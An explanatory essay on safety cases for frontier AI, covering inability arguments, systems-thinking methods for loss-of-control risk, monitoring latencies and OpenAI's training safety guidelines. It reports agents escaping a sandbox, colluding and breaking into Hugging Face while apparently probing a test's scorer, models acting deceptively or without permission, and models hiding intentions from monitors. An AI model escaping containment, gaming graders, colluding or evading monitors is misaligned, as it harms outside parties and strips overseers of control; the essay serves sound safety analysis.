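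New models also arrive too quickly to build up much of a service record. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, because the newer model was more deceptive and more inclined to act without permission. Even a month without an accident is weak evidence about the next month. A company can run many copies at once, and 1,200 copies working for an hour add up to 50 days of experience. But that experience covers only the first hour of each run, and OpenAI's persistent model took about an hour to get out of its sandbox.

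### Arguments from inability

A developer can avoid many of these problems by arguing that its model is incapable of the harm in question. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes such inability arguments. It is an early proposal that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why those models are safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

Arthur Goemans and colleagues, some of them at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks in 2024. Its top claim is that the model lacks any capability that would create an unacceptable risk of these attacks. The developer describes how somebody could do harm with the model's help and chooses test tasks to represent each way. It then decides which tools and how many attempts to give the model, and reports the results. For the bug-fixing agent, one risk might be a break-in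 at another firm, and the test might be to break into practice computers with known weaknesses. According to Lee and colleagues, the template makes capability tests a central part of the case because nobody can work out from a model's design what it will be able to do.

A critic can use the template to look for defeaters. The developer may have missed a way of doing harm, or chosen test tasks that are harder than the real ones, so that a model could fail the test and still cause the harm. The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a break-in once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 61% chance of failing all of 100 test runs. If 1,200 copies then each try once, independently, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will succeed.

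The argument also holds only for a limited time, because developers are trying to make their models more capable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. A developer with such evidence can't argue that its model is unable to attack computers, so it has to argue that the model won't attack them or that something will stop it.

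### Two broader proposals

Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York proposed the "BIG argument" (balanced, integrated and grounded) in 2025. A balanced argument weighs safety together with concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the ethical and social reasoning to the technical evidence, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, such as paying attention to context and matching effort to risk. The BIG argument uses York's existing methods, SACE for the whole system and AMLAS for its machine-learned parts, and adds an argument about dangerous behaviour that emerges from a general-purpose model's capabilities.

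The BIG argument starts from how a model is used, whereas an argument from inability starts from the model itself. For the bug-fixing agent, the firm would have to consider whose records the agent can reach and whether those people gain anything from the risk. Starting from use is an advantage because the same model could be harmless in one firm and dangerous in another. However, SACE works through a list of scenarios and the decisions in each, which is much harder to write for an agent that generates its own sequence of steps.

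Lee and colleagues provide components for building safety cases instead of a single argument. They sort claims into three types. For the bug-fixing agent, an assertion might be that it is acceptably safe to use on this code, a constraint might be that it never acts outside one folder, and a capability claim might be that it cannot break into other computers. They also sort arguments into five types and evidence into seven, and the types deliberately overlap. They offer patterns for four recurring problems: capabilities that developers discover only after training, comparisons without a known right answer, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a threshold. Their case study is a government system that evaluates tenders, which is very different from an agent with network access. The components should make safety cases easier to compare, but a writer could choose a suitable type for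 every claim and still leave out an important hazard.

### Systems methods applied to loss of control

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for hazards that tests of the AI model alone would miss. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to a company's code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled an imaginary AI developer that uses a coding agent internally, drawing on laws, research and real developers' public documents. They assumed the company already had sandboxes, monitoring and human review.

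They rejected fault trees and FMEA because these methods trace accidents to the failure of parts. They also rejected numerical risk models because there is no agreed way to break loss of control into steps, catastrophic cases have never happened, and tests of what a model tends to do are immature. They chose three other methods instead.

The first was STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA that checks an early description of a system for missing controllers, responsibilities and coordination. Carlucci and colleagues wrote the description from developers' published safety frameworks and found about 50 points to question. For example, the frameworks specified who could widen an agent's deployment, but not who could narrow it or who had the authority to pause. The developers may have settled these matters privately, but outsiders cannot check whether they have.

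The STPA control structure has three controllers above the company's code: a safety and security team, a human engineer and the agent itself. One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards don't match the model's real capabilities. An unsafe control action that could lead to this hazard is the safety team shutting the agent down too late. This could happen because the warning arrives late, or because the team recognises the danger but its decision procedure takes too long.

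The third method was FRAM, which looks for accidents that grow out of ordinary work. It produced four patterns:

- **Drift:** Managers under pressure to work faster allow more exceptions, switch off alarms that never find anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged. All the safeguards weaken together.
- **A new model:** The company upgrades the agent overnight, but has adjusted its monitors to the old one.
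- **Saturation:** The agent writes more and more of the code, including the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.
- **Anchoring:** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation of a change first, and then checks whether the code fits the explanation.

Drift can happen without a bad decision. For example, if reviewers have 100 hours a week for 200 changes, each change gets 30 minutes. If the agent's output doubles, each gets 15 minutes, although nobody has altered the review policy. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report figures such as the volume of changes per reviewer, the number of exceptions and the time from alert to intervention, with sensitive details going only to an auditor. In a safety case, these figures would be safety performance indicators.

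Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, so they could not show that any of the four patterns occurs, and they did not rank the hazards. They accept that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They also used language models to suggest loss scenarios, which may have skewed the list. An experienced engineer might have thought of a late shutdown without STPA. The second pattern looks more valuable because it fits OpenAI's account of its persistent model, published the following month.

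### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their ability to attack computers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked. According to OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible.

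A chain-of-events model treats the incident as a sequence in which the agents escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Preventing the first step would have prevented the rest, so the remedy under this model is a better sandbox. OpenAI did much of this work. According to Help Net Security, it isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

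A control-structure reading also asks what each controller needed to know:

| Controller | What it needed to know | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Which computers the test covered | About 700 joined an attack on an outside company |
| Staff running the test | Whether the agents were really isolated | The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files |
| Security team | Whether any agent had left the sandbox | Nobody stopped the agents in the 30 hours or more between the escape and the break-in |
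| Managers | Whether OpenAI's own agents were attacking anybody | They found out a week after the attack ended |

On the second reading, another remedy is to detect an escape quickly and stop the agents before they do harm. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test because the engineers who designed the monitoring had already studied the incident.

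A harder one came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a gap in the network restrictions. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The improved containment failed again within about two months, but the improved feedback worked. This supports the control-structure reading, though it is only one case, and the model had limited access and did little more than query a public chatbot.

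In July, premise 1 failed first, because the agents left the domain that the sandbox was supposed to enforce. The attack continued because premise 5 also failed. Isolation was an assumption, and nobody was monitoring it closely enough. Premise 2 probably failed too, since an analyst who treated the test as 1,200 separate experiments would have had no reason to list cooperation between agents as a hazard.

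Agents can still do a lot before staff stop them. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that hour, an agent that runs a command every five seconds can run 720 commands, and 700 such agents can run about half a million. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. Most of the delay therefore comes before anyone gives the order, as in the slow decisions that Carlucci and colleagues described.

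### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most capable models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards success. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

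The guidelines cover most of the five premises:

| Premise | What OpenAI proposes |
|---|---|
| 1. Domain | Sandboxes and networks that staff repeatedly attack to find gaps |
| 2. Hazards | A "dissent report", in which a colleague looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk |
| 3. Requirements | Reviews of the training tasks and graders, and tests that track whether the model recognises them as tests |
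| 4. Residual risk | Approval by senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto |
| 5. Assumptions in service | Live monitoring, an automatic pause if nobody answers a priority alert, and a plan to stop if a new finding invalidates the case |

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the dissent report and the vetoes, and adds that the training team must answer the dissent. This is a sensible defence against confirmation bias if the dissenter has enough time and nothing to fear. The automatic pause would have been useful in July if the monitoring had raised an alert. On premise 4, neither 卜 nor The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions a level of risk that would be too high, so the leaders may have to decide case by case. The Indian Express also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment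 inside or outside the company.

Thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He distrusts arguments that depend on listing the risks, and he would count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Counting these attempts would be easy to adopt and would give investigators many more cases to study, as near misses do in aviation.

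By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from there to the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developers:

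- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it in internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims could form the middle of a safety argument, but they are far from independent. A clean record in internal use is evidence only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt, so the third claim depends on the fourth. The second claim also depends on the fourth to some extent.

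### Whether the methods transfer

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving, wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with layers of protection against human error, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Carlucci and colleagues were able to apply STECA and STPA to a coding agent almost unchanged, which gives practical support for borrowing from such industries. FRAM needed one correction because it is based on the assumption that technology behaves much more consistently than people do, which is untrue of AI agents.

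Lee and colleagues, by contrast, argue that AI models break nearly all the premises of a conventional safety case, though they concede that traditional engineers already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change. The dispute is therefore partly about how much AI models differ from conventional systems, as it was for driverless cars.

Not all safety engineers think AI developers have borrowed their methods well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of AI safety cases from the standpoint of traditional safety assurance. The paper's definition of a safety case mentions only deployment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a safety case written only at deployment would have come too late. There is a precedent for starting earlier in the nuclear industry, where British operators need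 safety cases for commissioning a plant as well as for running it.

Redundancy transfers less well than Robinson's comparison suggests. Spare parts in an aircraft can fail together, but a gauge can measure a worn valve without the valve hiding its condition, whereas a model can hide its intentions from a monitor. Suppose a model tries to break its limits in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 1% of ordinary violations. Multiplying the two gives one undetected violation in 10,000 runs. But OpenAI explains that its monitors work best when a model states its intentions. If the model hides its reasons whenever it breaks a limit, and the monitor then misses half the violations, the rate rises to one undetected violation in 200 runs.

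Most accident models do not account for an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues point out that FRAM, for example, assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it would not fit such an agent. Computer security has long dealt with intelligent opponents, and an analyst could apply that experience to STPA by treating the agent in the diagram as a controller that may know about the safeguards. The analyst would then ask what the agent could do if it believed nobody was watching, and what it could do if it had learned how the monitor worked.
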